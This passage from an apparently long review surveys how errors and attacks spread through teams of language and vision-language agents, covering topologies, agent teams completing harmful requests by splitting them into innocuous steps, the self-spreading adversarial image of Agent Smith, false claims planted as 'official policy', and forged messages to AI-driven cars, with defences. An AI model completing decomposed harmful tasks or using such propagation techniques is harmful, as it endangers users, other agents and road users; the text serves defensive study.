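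An intermediate number of links gives only a small advantage in their other results. On six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with GPT-4o agents, randomly linked teams averaged 85.3%, chains 84.5%, trees 83.4% and fully connected teams 82.2%. The order also changed between tests. Chains did best of the four on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fully connected teams did best on MultiArith, which is also arithmetic. An ordinary debate averaged 87.5%, more than all four, even though debaters also read one another's answers. The way agents use their links therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of links.

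When Shen and colleagues gave a hostile prompt to a single GPT-4o agent, chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their accuracy, which appears to contradict the finding that chains resist errors. The experiment behind that finding averaged over every possible position of the faulty agent, whereas this one attacked a single agent. The two approaches can give very different results in a chain, where a fault in D is more than four times as likely to reach E as a fault in A. The experiments also used different models and different ways of making an agent faulty, so position may not fully explain the difference.

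### Requests that a team should refuse

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, studied a different kind of failure, in which a team of agents carries out a malicious user's harmful request, such as help with fraud. They recorded whether the team refused or completed the task. No one altered the messages between the agents. A refusal is like a correction, because one agent that recognises the harm may be able to stop the work.

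The tests used 100 harmful requests for agents that operate a web browser, 160 for agents that write code, and 44 for agents that operate a desktop computer. GPT-4o can process images, but the browser agents received a text list of each page's buttons, links and fields. Only the desktop agents worked from screenshots. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed alone and in teams with four specialists.

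| Setting | One agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

On browser tasks, the star was the riskiest structure, and the mesh completed fewer harmful tasks than a single agent. On code and desktop tasks, the chain was the riskiest structure and the star was the safest of the three teams.

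Hagag and colleagues attribute the browser results to what each agent could see. The star's hub received the whole request and broke it into small steps. A specialist might receive only an instruction to fill in a certain field, without seeing the original request or the other specialists' work, so it had no reason to object. Agents in the mesh could see the goal and refuse it themselves. The mesh refused 78% of the harmful requests at the planning stage, compared with 45% for the star.

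A chain of agents can weaken warning signs as well as errors. The coding chain, which passed each request from a designer to a coder, a reviewer and a tester, refused only 8.1% of requests while planning, compared with 84.4% for a single agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the usual order of engineering work made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

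The mesh's advantage over a single agent is small and limited to some cases. On browser tasks it amounted to three requests out of 100, and the same mesh completed only 81% of 42 harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent. Across 11 combinations of model and setting, covering GPT-4o and five other models, a mesh completed fewer harmful tasks than a single agent in three and more in six. The star's poor result in the browser did not hold for every model either. With Qwen3-VL, the star completed 37% of harmful tasks, against 21% for the chain and 20% for the mesh, but with Llama-70B, the mesh completed 36%, the star 35% and the chain 26%. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% in each of these browser teams, so the structure makes little difference when the model reliably refuses.

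The desktop results are the most relevant to vision-language teams, but they rest on very few cases. Each of the 44 harmful tasks accounts for 2.3 percentage points, and GPT-4o's star and chain differ by only three tasks. With GPT-5.4, the single agent and the chain each completed five harmful tasks, while the star and the mesh each completed three. With GPT-5-mini, the chain completed seven, the mesh five, and the star and the single agent two each. For all three models, the chain completed at least as many harmful tasks as any other arrangement, which is suggestive, but the samples are too small to rank the arrangements.

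Other design choices changed the results more than the communication structure did. In the star, GPT-4o completed 3% of harmful browser tasks when the hub directed one general-purpose agent step by step, and 38% when it divided the actions between two specialists. The comparison of structures is not fully controlled, because the star had a fifth agent as its hub while the chain and the mesh had only the four specialists.

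These experiments do not measure how a misread image spreads, because a team that completes a harmful request may have understood it correctly. The problem of partial views probably applies to mistakes too, since an agent that knows only its own small step cannot notice that the whole task has gone wrong.

### Structures that a program designs

A program can learn to draw a graph for each question instead of using a chain or a mesh for every task. Four such methods reportedly show strong resistance to faulty agents. Shen and colleagues built EIB-Learner after their experiments with links. It combines a sparse graph and a dense one in proportions that depend on the question. *GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assembles a team from ready-made groups, such as a solver with a verifier, and then links the groups. In *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each agent chooses in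 every round whether to work alone, broadcast to everyone, query one colleague, collect everyone's answers, pass its work on for checking or debate with a partner. *RADAR* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds the graph one agent at a time and is designed to avoid links that would deliver the same information twice.

| Method | Model | Faulty agents | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIB-Learner | GPT-4o | One | 1.24% |
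| GoAgent | GPT-4o | One | 91.5% to 89.5% on MMLU |
| Agent Q-Mix | GPT-OSS-120B | One of three | 92.9% to 90.0% on MMLU-Pro |
| RADAR | GPT-4o-mini | Two of five | Almost none on MMLU |

All the tests used text, and in each case the team that designed the method also chose the attack. The attackers simply gave agents hostile prompts or told them to lie, without studying the learned graph to find its weakest point. An attacker who knew which agent the program usually places last, or links to most of the others, might do much more damage.

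The samples are also small. Agent Q-Mix's loss of 2.86 points is two questions on a test of 70. On the same test, an ordinary debate lost six questions, and the systems GPTSwarm and AutoGen lost seven each. GoAgent's scores are all consistent with a test of 153 questions, which would make its loss three questions.

Two of the papers give conflicting results for ARG-Designer, an older method that adds agents and links one by one. Chen and colleagues report that its accuracy dropped sharply when they attacked one agent. Zhang and colleagues attacked two agents out of five and found it fairly robust, with a loss of about 1.05%. Both used MMLU, but with different models and prompts. A method that is inherently fragile against one hostile agent seems unlikely to be robust against two, so the results probably depend more on the particular attacks than on the graph.

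The explanations for the methods' robustness are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents learn to communicate in ways that reduce an unreliable agent's influence, but the training rewards accuracy and low token use, with no separate reward for isolating a faulty agent. GoAgent similarly learns from the smallest graphs that produced a correct answer. Shen and colleagues also tested AgentPrune and AgentDropout, two learned methods that remove links or agents, in their experiments with right and wrong answers. Neither balanced errors and corrections better than random graphs with an intermediate number of links.

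### Why the rankings conflict

Some experiments could not have shown a difference between structures even if one existed. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one error in small text-based teams built with six popular frameworks. The final rate of spread was 100% in both stars, both meshes and one of the two chains, and 89% in the other chain. In the paper's model of these frameworks, agents add their messages to a shared record that others may read later, so an error may reach everyone even in a team arranged as a chain. Also, when nearly every agent accepts the error, no structure can do much worse than another.

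Other comparisons change several things at once. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found strongly significant differences between a chain of 12 agents, a star with four outer agents and a judge, and a mesh of four agents that took a majority vote. But an error in the chain could pass through three times as many agents as in the mesh, and each team reached its decision in a different way, so the differences can't be attributed to communication structure alone.

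The damage a fault does depends on more than how early it occurs. In the worked example, an early error is the least dangerous because many later agents can reject it. Huang and colleagues found a slight tendency in the opposite direction when they used AutoTransform, with faults doing more damage in agents that assign work. MetaGPT's programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who comes early in the chain, and 26.8 with a faulty coder. Camel's was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. These gaps are only about seven or eight problems out of 164, but there is a good reason to expect them. A tester can run a faulty program and see it fail, while a coder who receives a faulty specification may have nothing to compare it with. An error that later agents treat as an instruction can therefore cross every link with a probability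 close to one.

How the final decision is made can reverse a result even when the links stay the same. With a corrupted hub, the star in the worked example fails every time if the hub decides and 82% of the time if the agents vote. If the hub is sound and one outer agent is corrupted, it may be better to let the hub decide, because it has read all the answers. Tests that corrupt an outer agent will therefore tend to favour structures with a central judge, as in MAD, where the faulty agent was a debater. Huang and colleagues' main comparison did not include a corrupted judge, which would give very different results.

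The task determines how easily the next agent can spot an error and how much harm a small error does. One wrong line can make an entire program fail, while one wrong word in a translation may lower the score only slightly. The task also affects how work is divided. In Hagag and colleagues' tests, the star structure was dangerous for browser tasks because they break into clicks and entries that look harmless individually. In their coding tests, several specialists could run code themselves, so they had more chance to see what it did.

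What each agent can see is at least partly independent of the communication graph. In the same study, when every GPT-4o agent could read the full history of the others' actions and reasoning, the share of harmful coding tasks completed rose from 17.5% to 23.8% for the star team but fell from 20.6% to 15.0% for the mesh team. On desktop tasks, the same access raised the number of harmful tasks the mesh team completed from six to eight.

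A chain limits the damage only if the agents along it have some way to reject an error. In a vision-language team, the most important thing an agent can see is the image. Suppose all five agents in the chain have the photo, and checking it lowers the probability of adopting a false description from 0.6 to 0.3. An error in A then reaches E less than 1% of the time, down from 13%. If only A has the photo, the others can't check its description, and the probability of adoption might be 0.9. The same error then reaches E 66% of the time, although the graph is the same. The probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 are illustrative, and a model that has the photo won't necessarily check a claim against it.

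## When does an error spread through a large population of agents?

An error spreads through a large population when each affected agent passes it to more than one other agent, on average, before getting rid of it. Below that threshold, the error dies out regardless of population size. In the clearest demonstration, a 2024 simulation, a manipulated image reached nearly all of a million small VLM agents because each agent stored the image and then showed it to others. Two later defences controlled the spread of such images in simulations with 128 agents. The same mathematics fits false statements less well because agents can reword, correct or contradict them. The evidence on false statements also comes from small text-only teams.

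### Deriving the threshold

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) adapts a standard model of infectious disease to agents that talk in pairs. In each round, the agents split at random into equal groups of questioners and answerers, and each questioner talks to one answerer. If the questioner carries a harmful image and the answerer does not, the questioner passes it on with probability β. Every carrier loses the image with probability γ. Answerers never pass it to questioners.

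Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. In any one pair, the questioner carries it and the answerer doesn't with probability c(1 − c). With N agents there are N/2 pairs, so the expected number of new carriers is βc(1 − c)N/2. Dividing by N and subtracting the carriers that recover gives the share in the next round:

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)cₜ + βcₜ(1 − cₜ)/2

While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, and each round multiplies their share by about 1 + β/2 − γ. The share therefore grows only if

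β > 2γ

The same condition follows from counting the agents that one carrier infects. A carrier asks the questions in half the rounds, so it infects about β/2 agents per round, and it keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average. It therefore infects β/(2γ) others, and the image spreads if that number is above one. Growth stops when the share of agents carrying the image reaches 1 − 2γ/β, because recoveries then balance new infections.

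The table gives an illustrative case on each side of the threshold. The first case starts from a single agent in a population of 1,000.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the image on (β) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of losing it per round (γ) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Agents infected per carrier | 4 | 0.8 |
| Carriers at the start | 0.1% | 10% |
| Carriers after 10 rounds | 1.4% | 2.7% |
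| Carriers after 20 rounds | 16% | 0.9% |
| Carriers in the long run | 75% | 0% |

Above the threshold, a larger population gives little protection, because the number of rounds an error takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of N. If β is 1 and no carrier recovers, spreading from one carrier to a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than spreading to a million.

The equation tracks averages, so it leaves out chance. A single carrier may lose the image before passing it on. If infection and recovery are independent, an outbreak that starts from one agent in the first case would still die out about one time in six.

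### One image and a million agents

The agents in Gu and colleagues' main simulations ran on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small VLM from 2023. Each agent had a text record of its last three chats and an album of its last ten images. In each chat, the questioner wrote a short plan, and a retrieval program picked the image from the questioner's album that best matched it. The questioner sent this image with a question to the answerer, which replied and added the image to its own album, replacing the oldest one.

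Memory lets an image outlast the conversation in which it arrived. An agent receives a new image only when it answers, which happens about every second round, so an image stays in a ten-image album for about 20 rounds. During that time the agent asks about ten questions, and an ordinary image has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being sent with each. It therefore produces about one copy of itself, which puts it at the threshold. The average must be exactly one, because each new copy pushes another image out of an album.

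The harmful image was far above the threshold because the retrieval program selected it almost every time, whatever the plan. It could be copied about ten times before leaving an album. Agents passed these copies to new agents in pairwise exchanges, and each new agent then began sending out copies too.

With 256 agents and one initial carrier, 81% to 91% of the agents were behaving harmfully in round 16, and about 98% or more in round 24. Attacking one agent per round with an image that didn't spread would have compromised only an eighth of them after 32 rounds. In the largest simulation, the spreading image took 27 to 31 rounds to reach nearly all of a million agents.

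To save computing time, Gu and colleagues started their largest run with the image in 1,024 albums, about one in every thousand. The paper's summary gives the impression that this run started from a single agent, as the smaller simulations did. By their formula, starting from one agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds, which is still fast.

Shorter memories slowed the spread. In round 16, 44% to 56% of agents with two-image albums were behaving harmfully, compared with 78% to 90% of those with ten-image albums. With two-image albums, the share still reached 90% after about 23 rounds. The simple model predicts that it should level off at 50% or less, because an image should last about four rounds in a two-image album, which gives a γ of 0.25. Carriers probably recover less often than the model assumes because they keep receiving fresh copies once the image is common. The threshold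 is therefore a better guide to whether an outbreak starts than to how far it spreads.

An agent can also carry the image without acting on it. In some unsuccessful runs, the image spread quickly but most carriers behaved normally or nearly so. Counting only harmful answers would miss these carriers.

This kind of infection has features of both transmitted and common-cause errors. Messages deliver the image, but each agent goes wrong by processing the image itself, without having to believe another agent. Cutting the links would prevent new infections but leave the image in the agents' albums. If an experimenter then asked each agent again, most would still fail, and the error would appear to have a common cause. A text message written to persuade agents to pass it on infected none of them in the same simulations.

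### Spreading a cure

Any defence that brings β down to 2γ or less will eventually stop the infection in this model. Since β cannot exceed 1, removing the image from at least half of the carriers in each round is always enough. Gu and colleagues left open how to do this in practice.

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for an operator who controls only a few of the agents. The controlled agents use a model to check their own answers for signs of infection. When an agent finds an infected answer, it creates a "cure", a harmless image that the retrieval program ranks above the harmful one. The cure spreads from album to album as the harmful image does, and an agent that holds both images shows others the cure. This raises the recovery rate, which increases further as more agents hold the cure.

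The guarantee compares two probabilities. Let ε be the chance that a cured questioner cures an infected answerer, and η the chance that an infected questioner reinfects a cured answerer. If ε is greater than η, the infected share tends to zero over time. The reason is easiest to see once every agent is either infected or cured. Pairs with a cured questioner and an infected answerer are then exactly as common as the reverse, so the infected share i changes as follows:

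iₜ₊₁ = iₜ − (ε − η)iₜ(1 − iₜ)/2

The proof assumes that agents have unlimited chat histories, that they almost never recover without the cure, and that the retrieval program ranks the cure above the harmful image on average. The agents in the experiments remembered only three chats and ten images, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. The proof also covers only the eventual outcome, so every agent could become infected before then.

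Wu and colleagues simulated 128 LLaVA-1.5-7B agents and controlled four of them to defend the population against a harmful image. Across several versions of the attack, infection peaked at 55% to 78% and fell to about 3% or less by round 50, compared with 94% to 99% without the defence. But by round 32, 84% to 92% of the agents had shown signs of infection at least once. Controlling 16 agents lowered the peak to about 40%. A single check for the harmful image was right 85% of the time, but the defence doesn't need a very accurate detector because the controlled agents meet the image repeatedly.

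The cure makes conversations monotonous because agents keep retrieving the same one or two images, and the information that the infection displaced cannot be fully recovered. An attacker can also respond with a new image that ranks above the cure. Wu and colleagues tested one such response, and the second wave of infection was much smaller than the first, but the attacker could try again.

### Looking ahead before talking

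In the defence that Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, propose, every agent tests itself before it talks to others. It simulates conversations between four personas, all of which use its own album. A healthy agent's personas choose varied images and say varied things, while an infected agent's personas keep returning to the same image and similar content. The variety of the images is their entropy,

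E = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of choices that went to each image. Entropy is zero if every persona chooses the same one. An agent counts as infected if both its images and its text are less varied than is normal in a healthy population.

An infected agent then looks for the image responsible. If its behaviour has just changed sharply, it deletes the newest image. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting any half that fails until three or fewer suspect images remain. It then deletes those images.

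In simulations of 128 agents, four of which carried the image at the start, at most 5.5% ever showed signs of infection under the new defence, and never more than 3.1% at once. In most settings no agent showed signs of infection, because the agents deleted the image before the first real conversation. With Cowpox, nearly every agent became infected at some point in most settings. The new defence also kept the retrieved images as varied as in a healthy population, while with Cowpox their entropy over the 64 rounds was only 41% to 60% of normal. With a different model, InternVL2-8B, the new defence preserved only 54% of normal entropy.

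The comparison with Cowpox is not quite even, because Cowpox runs on only a few agents. Its designers assumed that an operator may not be able to modify the rest. The new defence runs on every agent, including those that carry the image at the start. An attacker who operates the first agent would switch off its check, although the other agents could still delete the image when it reached them.

In a separate test with 800 agents, the check identified 88% to 100% of infected agents, which helps explain why the infection rarely got started. In another test, the deletion procedure removed 97.7% of harmful images. Multiplying the lower detection rate by the removal rate suggests that at least 86% of carriers recover in each round, far more than the half that the threshold requires.

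Ma and colleagues describe 70% of the 800 agents as infected, but their precision, recall and accuracy fit a population in which 30% were. They also report identical results, to two decimal places, for two different VLMs, both without a defence and with Cowpox, which is probably a copying error. The check wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of healthy agents, and the deletion procedure removed nearly a fifth of the harmless images. Ma and colleagues argue that attackers would find the check hard to evade, because an image must dominate retrieval to spread and the check detects that dominance, but they did not test an attacker who tried to evade it.

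### When the error is a statement

An agent can reword a false statement or act on it without repeating it, whereas an image arrives as an exact copy. *From Spark to Fire*, the study in which a planted error reached nearly every agent in small text-based teams, therefore counts an agent as having adopted a statement if the agent's output asserts it or depends on it. The probability that agent *i* has adopted the statement by round *t* is sᵢ(t), and S(t) is the average over all agents. A team reaches *false consensus* when S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds, so an error that agents briefly accept and then correct does not count.

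The probability changes from one round to the next as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − Πⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that have already adopted the statement and drop it with probability δ, and the second covers new adoption. Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j* and 0 otherwise, and β is the chance that reading one agent with the error leads to adoption. The product is the chance that none of the messages leads to adoption. If β is 0.4 and an agent reads three others that all assert the error, it adopts the error with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

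While the error is rare, it grows if βρ(A) > δ. The spectral radius ρ(A) measures how strongly the team's links recirculate an error. It is 5 in a fully connected team of six and 0 in a strict chain, where nothing returns to an earlier agent. A chain therefore never meets the condition, but an error can still travel along it once and reach the final answer, so the condition is a poor test of whether a chain is safe.

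Fitting the equation to the experiments gave values of δ between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped an error after adopting it. With δ this low, nearly any team with feedback exceeds the threshold, so *From Spark to Fire* treats the threshold as a heuristic rather than a calibrated prediction.

The equation also ignores correct answers from other agents. It assigns an agent that reads one wrong answer and three right ones the same chance of adopting the error as an agent that reads only the wrong one. This conflicts with Hao and colleagues' finding that the number of peers on each side strongly affects what an agent does.

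How far an error spread depended on where it started, how it entered and how it was worded. In two star-shaped teams, an error that started at the hub reached every agent, while one that started at an outer agent reached only 10% to 16% of agents on average. In the runs with near-total spread, the researchers planted the error in the first agent's standing instructions. When they instead inserted a bare false claim as a message, it reached the final product in at most 12% of tasks in nearly every setting. Presenting the claim as official policy raised this to 85% or more in five of the six frameworks.

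The study also reports that errors become harder to correct over time, but its evidence is weak. The study measures how much contaminated text a team produced before the correction, which naturally increases the later the correction comes.

### Checking claims on the way

*From Spark to Fire* uses a program to limit the spread of errors. The program intercepts messages, splits them into single claims, and compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones. It lets matching claims through and returns claims that contradict the record to the sender for rewriting. The fastest mode lets uncertain claims through with a warning, the balanced mode checks the ones from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all.

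The table averages results over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. The second column is the share of runs whose result did not contain the error, and the third is the share whose result was also usable.

| Defence | Result without the error | Usable result without the error | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
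| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail (checks whole messages) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard (checks who may pass work to whom) | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The last two defences often kept the error out by stopping the team from finishing its work. Claim checking avoided this, probably because it removes one sentence at a time. In the model, it lowers β by blocking false claims and raises δ by prompting corrections. Blocking was essential, because when the program detected false claims without blocking them, only 3% of runs avoided the error, about the same as with no defence.

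Protection was weaker in some cases than the averages suggest. In the star-shaped framework LangGraph, the fast mode protected only 58% of runs against claims presented as official policy. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A real team would often face claims that its records don't cover.

### Reproduction numbers in a team of six

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) estimated a number for false claims similar to a disease's reproduction number, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. Six text-only agents, running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The table shows the results under attack, without a defence. The amplification factor is the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first. In a scale-free network,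 a few agents have many more links than the rest.

| Structure | Reproduction number | Amplification factor | Average cascade size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 1.18 | 2.1 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 1.37 | 4.8 |
| Scale-free | 1.21 | 1.45 | 5.6 |

The order is plausible because hubs and dense links give a claim more ways to spread. A defence that gives unreliable agents less weight, checks claims and disconnects the worst agents lowered the three numbers to 0.61, 0.81 and 0.92. Without the defence, the number rose from 0.89 in teams of three to 1.31 in teams of twelve.

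These are not reproduction numbers in the usual sense, however. Jamshidi did not count how many agents each false claim infected. A formula estimates the probability that one agent adopts another's claim from the claim's confidence, the disagreement between the agents and their positions in the network. The reproduction number is the sum of these probabilities for each agent, averaged over the team:

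R₀ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ

Some of the reported reproduction numbers are hard to interpret. A single agent has a reproduction number of 0.34, although it has no other agent to infect. Undisturbed teams have a number of 0.34 in one comparison and 0.04 in another. False claims in the ring increased by 18%, even though a number below one should mean that they die out. New errors that agents make on their own could explain the increase, but in that case the number can't be used to predict whether a team's errors will grow.

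The choice of model made about as much difference as the structure. All-DeepSeek teams had a reproduction number of 0.92, and all-GPT-5.3 teams had 1.22. The mixed team's 1.08 was close to the average of the three single-model teams, so mixing models gave no special protection.

### Where the analogy with disease breaks down

In most of the simulated VLM populations, every agent used the same model and retrieval program, so an image that worked on one agent worked on all of them. Gu and colleagues also tried a population split evenly between LLaVA and InstructBLIP agents, and nearly all became infected, but they had prepared the image for both models. A model they hadn't prepared it for might be immune. Even so, if each carrier would otherwise infect ten others, the image would still spread unless about nine in ten agents were immune.

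Random pairing is also unrealistic, and assuming it can make the predicted spread too fast or too slow. Agents that mostly talk to the same few others often contact agents that already have the error, which slows its spread. A hub can speed it up. In a star with 1,000 outer agents, ρ(A) is about 32, so by the condition in *From Spark to Fire* an error could grow even if agents were 30 times as likely to drop it as to adopt it from any one message.

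The VLMs in these simulations have at most 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, far behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might refuse to act on the image, but the agent could still store it and pass it on, because a separate retrieval program decides what each agent shows to the others. Whether newer agents would stop the spread therefore depends on their memory systems as well as their models.

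Few real teams are nearly as large as these simulations, since organisations rarely connect agents by design, as Reid and colleagues found. In a team of six, an error runs out of new agents to reach after a step or two, so its early growth rate is a poor guide to the final answer. In a population of thousands, an operator could measure how often agents forward a stored item and how long they keep it. Halving either one halves the number of agents that each carrier infects, which stops an outbreak only if that number was at most two.

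## What do false messages do to vehicles that drive cooperatively?

False messages can make cooperating cars do worse than cars that drive alone, at least in simulation. In the most detailed experiment, altered messages cut the average driving score from 55.94 to 30.31, below the 34.72 the cars scored without messages. The score fell mostly because cars failed to finish their routes, though they crashed less often than cars driving alone. Lost and delayed messages removed much of the benefit of cooperation. A set of checks recovered most of the lost score, but it relied on a stronger model than the one driving and was too slow for real traffic.

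### From a camera image to a driving decision

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoop*, tested simulated cars built on the LangCoop system. Each car repeats four steps:

1. A VLM examines recent camera images and writes about the scene, the objects in it, where the car needs to go and what it intends to do.
2. The car adds its position, speed and heading, and sends the message to connected cars within 200 metres.
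3. Each recipient converts the description to its own viewpoint.
4. The recipient's VLM chooses an action from its own images, its own description and the converted messages.

The third step matters because a pedestrian on one driver's right is on an oncoming driver's left. A model first turns each phrase into an object, a distance, an angle and a confidence value. "A red vehicle nearby in front", for example, becomes a red vehicle at 4 metres and 0 degrees, with a confidence of only 0.3 because "nearby" is vague. A program then calculates

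p_r = R p_s + t

Here p_s and p_r are the object's positions relative to the sender and the recipient, R is the rotation between the two cars' headings, and t is the sender's position relative to the recipient. Finally, a model turns the result back into a sentence.

Suppose the sender is 20 metres ahead of the recipient and facing it, and reports a pedestrian 5 metres in front of itself and 4 metres to its right. For the recipient, the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left. The rotation R and translation t that convert the coordinates depend on the position and heading the sender reports, so a false heading alone would misplace every object in an otherwise true message.

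The messages strongly affect how these cars drive. When Gao and colleagues tested LangCoop with two cars in ten scenarios, text messages raised one car's driving score from 13.5 to 35.1 and the other's from 11.4 to 42.8. In one run, a car that had planned to continue slowed down after the car ahead announced that it was slowing, and a false announcement might well have had the same effect.

### Lost, delayed, altered and forged messages

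The SafeCoop experiment used 32 critical scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. Four connected cars shared the road with other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model far behind the best of late 2026, drove the cars and also wrote the false content. Gao and colleagues disturbed the messages in four ways:

- They dropped parts of messages, or cut communication between two cars entirely.
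- They replaced a current message with an older one, or sent both.
- They altered the content by inventing an emergency, moving or removing objects, changing a car's stated intentions, or adding errors to its position and speed.
- They forged extra senders to support the altered content.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1. Each time the car hits something, the factor is multiplied by 0.5 for a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a fixed object. Other infractions, such as running out of time, multiply it by 0.7. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one other vehicle scores 48. The last three columns of the table give collisions per kilometre.

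| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrians | Vehicles | Fixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cooperation | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Driving alone | 34.72 | 55.71% | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Lost messages | 39.60 | 58.02% | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Delayed messages | 42.30 | 58.08% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Altered content | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
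| Altered content, forged senders | 35.13 | 49.32% | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Vehicles that cooperated honestly scored 21 points higher than vehicles driving alone. Lost messages removed about three quarters of that benefit, and delayed messages removed about two thirds. The score fell below that of driving alone only when message content was altered without forging the sender.

The order is different for collisions. Cars that lost messages had the most, with 2.9 per kilometre for the three kinds of collision combined, compared with 2.4 for cars driving alone and 1.4 for cars that received altered messages.

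The low score for altered content mostly reflects unfinished routes. Dividing each driving score by the percentage of the route completed gives a rough average for the penalty factor. Altered content lowered this factor by only 8%, from 0.78 to 0.71, but lowered route completion by 41%. This is probably because a car that brakes for an invented motorcycle may hit nothing but also makes little progress. On a real road, a car that stops without cause could still endanger the traffic behind it.

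The cars whose messages were lost got a higher driving score than cars driving alone, even though they crashed more per kilometre. This may be because the score also penalises timeouts and slow driving, and the cars driving alone took longer on average.

### Why forged senders did not help the attack

In the driving experiment, the score rose from 30.31 with altered content alone to 35.13 with three forged senders, 37.78 with ten and 35.51 with twenty. This is unexpected, because forged senders should make a false claim more convincing. In Hao and colleagues' text-only teams, the number of peers that agreed on an answer strongly affected whether an agent adopted it.

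Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra text helped by giving the model more computation before it chose an action. To test this, they replaced all the messages with strings of dots. The score was 34.72 without dots, 35.24 with 1,024 characters and 40.02 with 4,096.

This explanation is possible, but unrelated Wikipedia sentences generally lowered VLMs' performance on questions about images, which counts somewhat against it. Chance cannot be ruled out either, because Gao and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between repeated runs.

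Both explanations complicate the comparison with driving alone. If extra text helps, the fair baseline is a lone car with filler text, which scores about 40. Against that baseline, altered content lowers the score by ten points instead of four, and cooperation brings no benefit when messages are lost. If the five-point gain from dots was due to chance, the four-point gap between altered content and driving alone could be too. The 26-point fall from honest cooperation is much larger, so it is more credible.

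### Three checks on every message

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that the security now deployed in vehicle networks cannot verify whether a message is true. The SafeCoop defence therefore checks what each message claims:

- The "firewall" uses a model to look for harmful information or malicious intent in the wording.
- The perception check compares the converted description with the recipient's front-camera image. It ignores areas that the camera does not cover.
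- The consensus check compares the message with those of the other cars, with the recipient's own description and with the sender's previous message, then averages the three results.

Each check gives a score from 1 to 5. Gao and colleagues call it a trust score, although a higher number means less trust. The defence averages the three scores,

s = (s_firewall + s_perception + s_consensus) / 3

and discards the message if *s* is above 2.5.

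Under this rule, no single check can reject a message. If one check gives the maximum of 5 and the other two give 1, the average is only 2.33. This is a particular weakness for hazards the recipient cannot see, where cooperation should help most. If a message invents a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, the camera cannot show that the pedestrian isn't there, so the message would be rejected only if both its wording and the other messages looked suspicious.

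Even so, the defence raised the score with altered content from 30.31 to 51.27, recovering 82% of the loss. Gao and colleagues also added the checks one at a time. In the table, F1 measures how well the defence identified corrupted senders, combining the share of flagged senders that were corrupted with the share of corrupted senders that were flagged. A perfect score is 100%.

| Checks in use | Score, delayed messages | F1, delayed messages | Score, altered and forged | F1, altered and forged |
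|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.30 | – | 35.13 | – |
| Firewall | 41.00 | 14.7% | 49.29 | 55.2% |
| Firewall and perception | 45.19 | 28.6% | 51.78 | 62.1% |
| All three | 46.26 | 33.4% | 52.62 | 67.3% |

The firewall alone, which uses no images, provided about four fifths of the improvement against altered and forged messages. The false messages must often have been recognisable from their wording, perhaps because many described sudden emergencies. False messages in calmer language might be harder to catch. The firewall did not help against delayed messages, which were true when written, so their wording does not show that they are out of date.

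With altered and forged messages, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.43 per kilometre with the firewall alone to 0.65 with all three checks, although Gao and colleagues write that the full defence had the lowest collision rates.

### A stronger model, and more time

GPT-4.1 ran the defence while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini drove. When GPT-4.1-mini ran the defence itself, its F1 against altered and forged messages was only 14.5%, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4.1. Cars that relied on the driving model to check their messages would have had little protection. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 74.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 72.5%, but Gao and colleagues did not report driving scores for these defences. Testing GPT-4.1 as the driver too would show how much of the recovery came from the checks and how much from using a better model.

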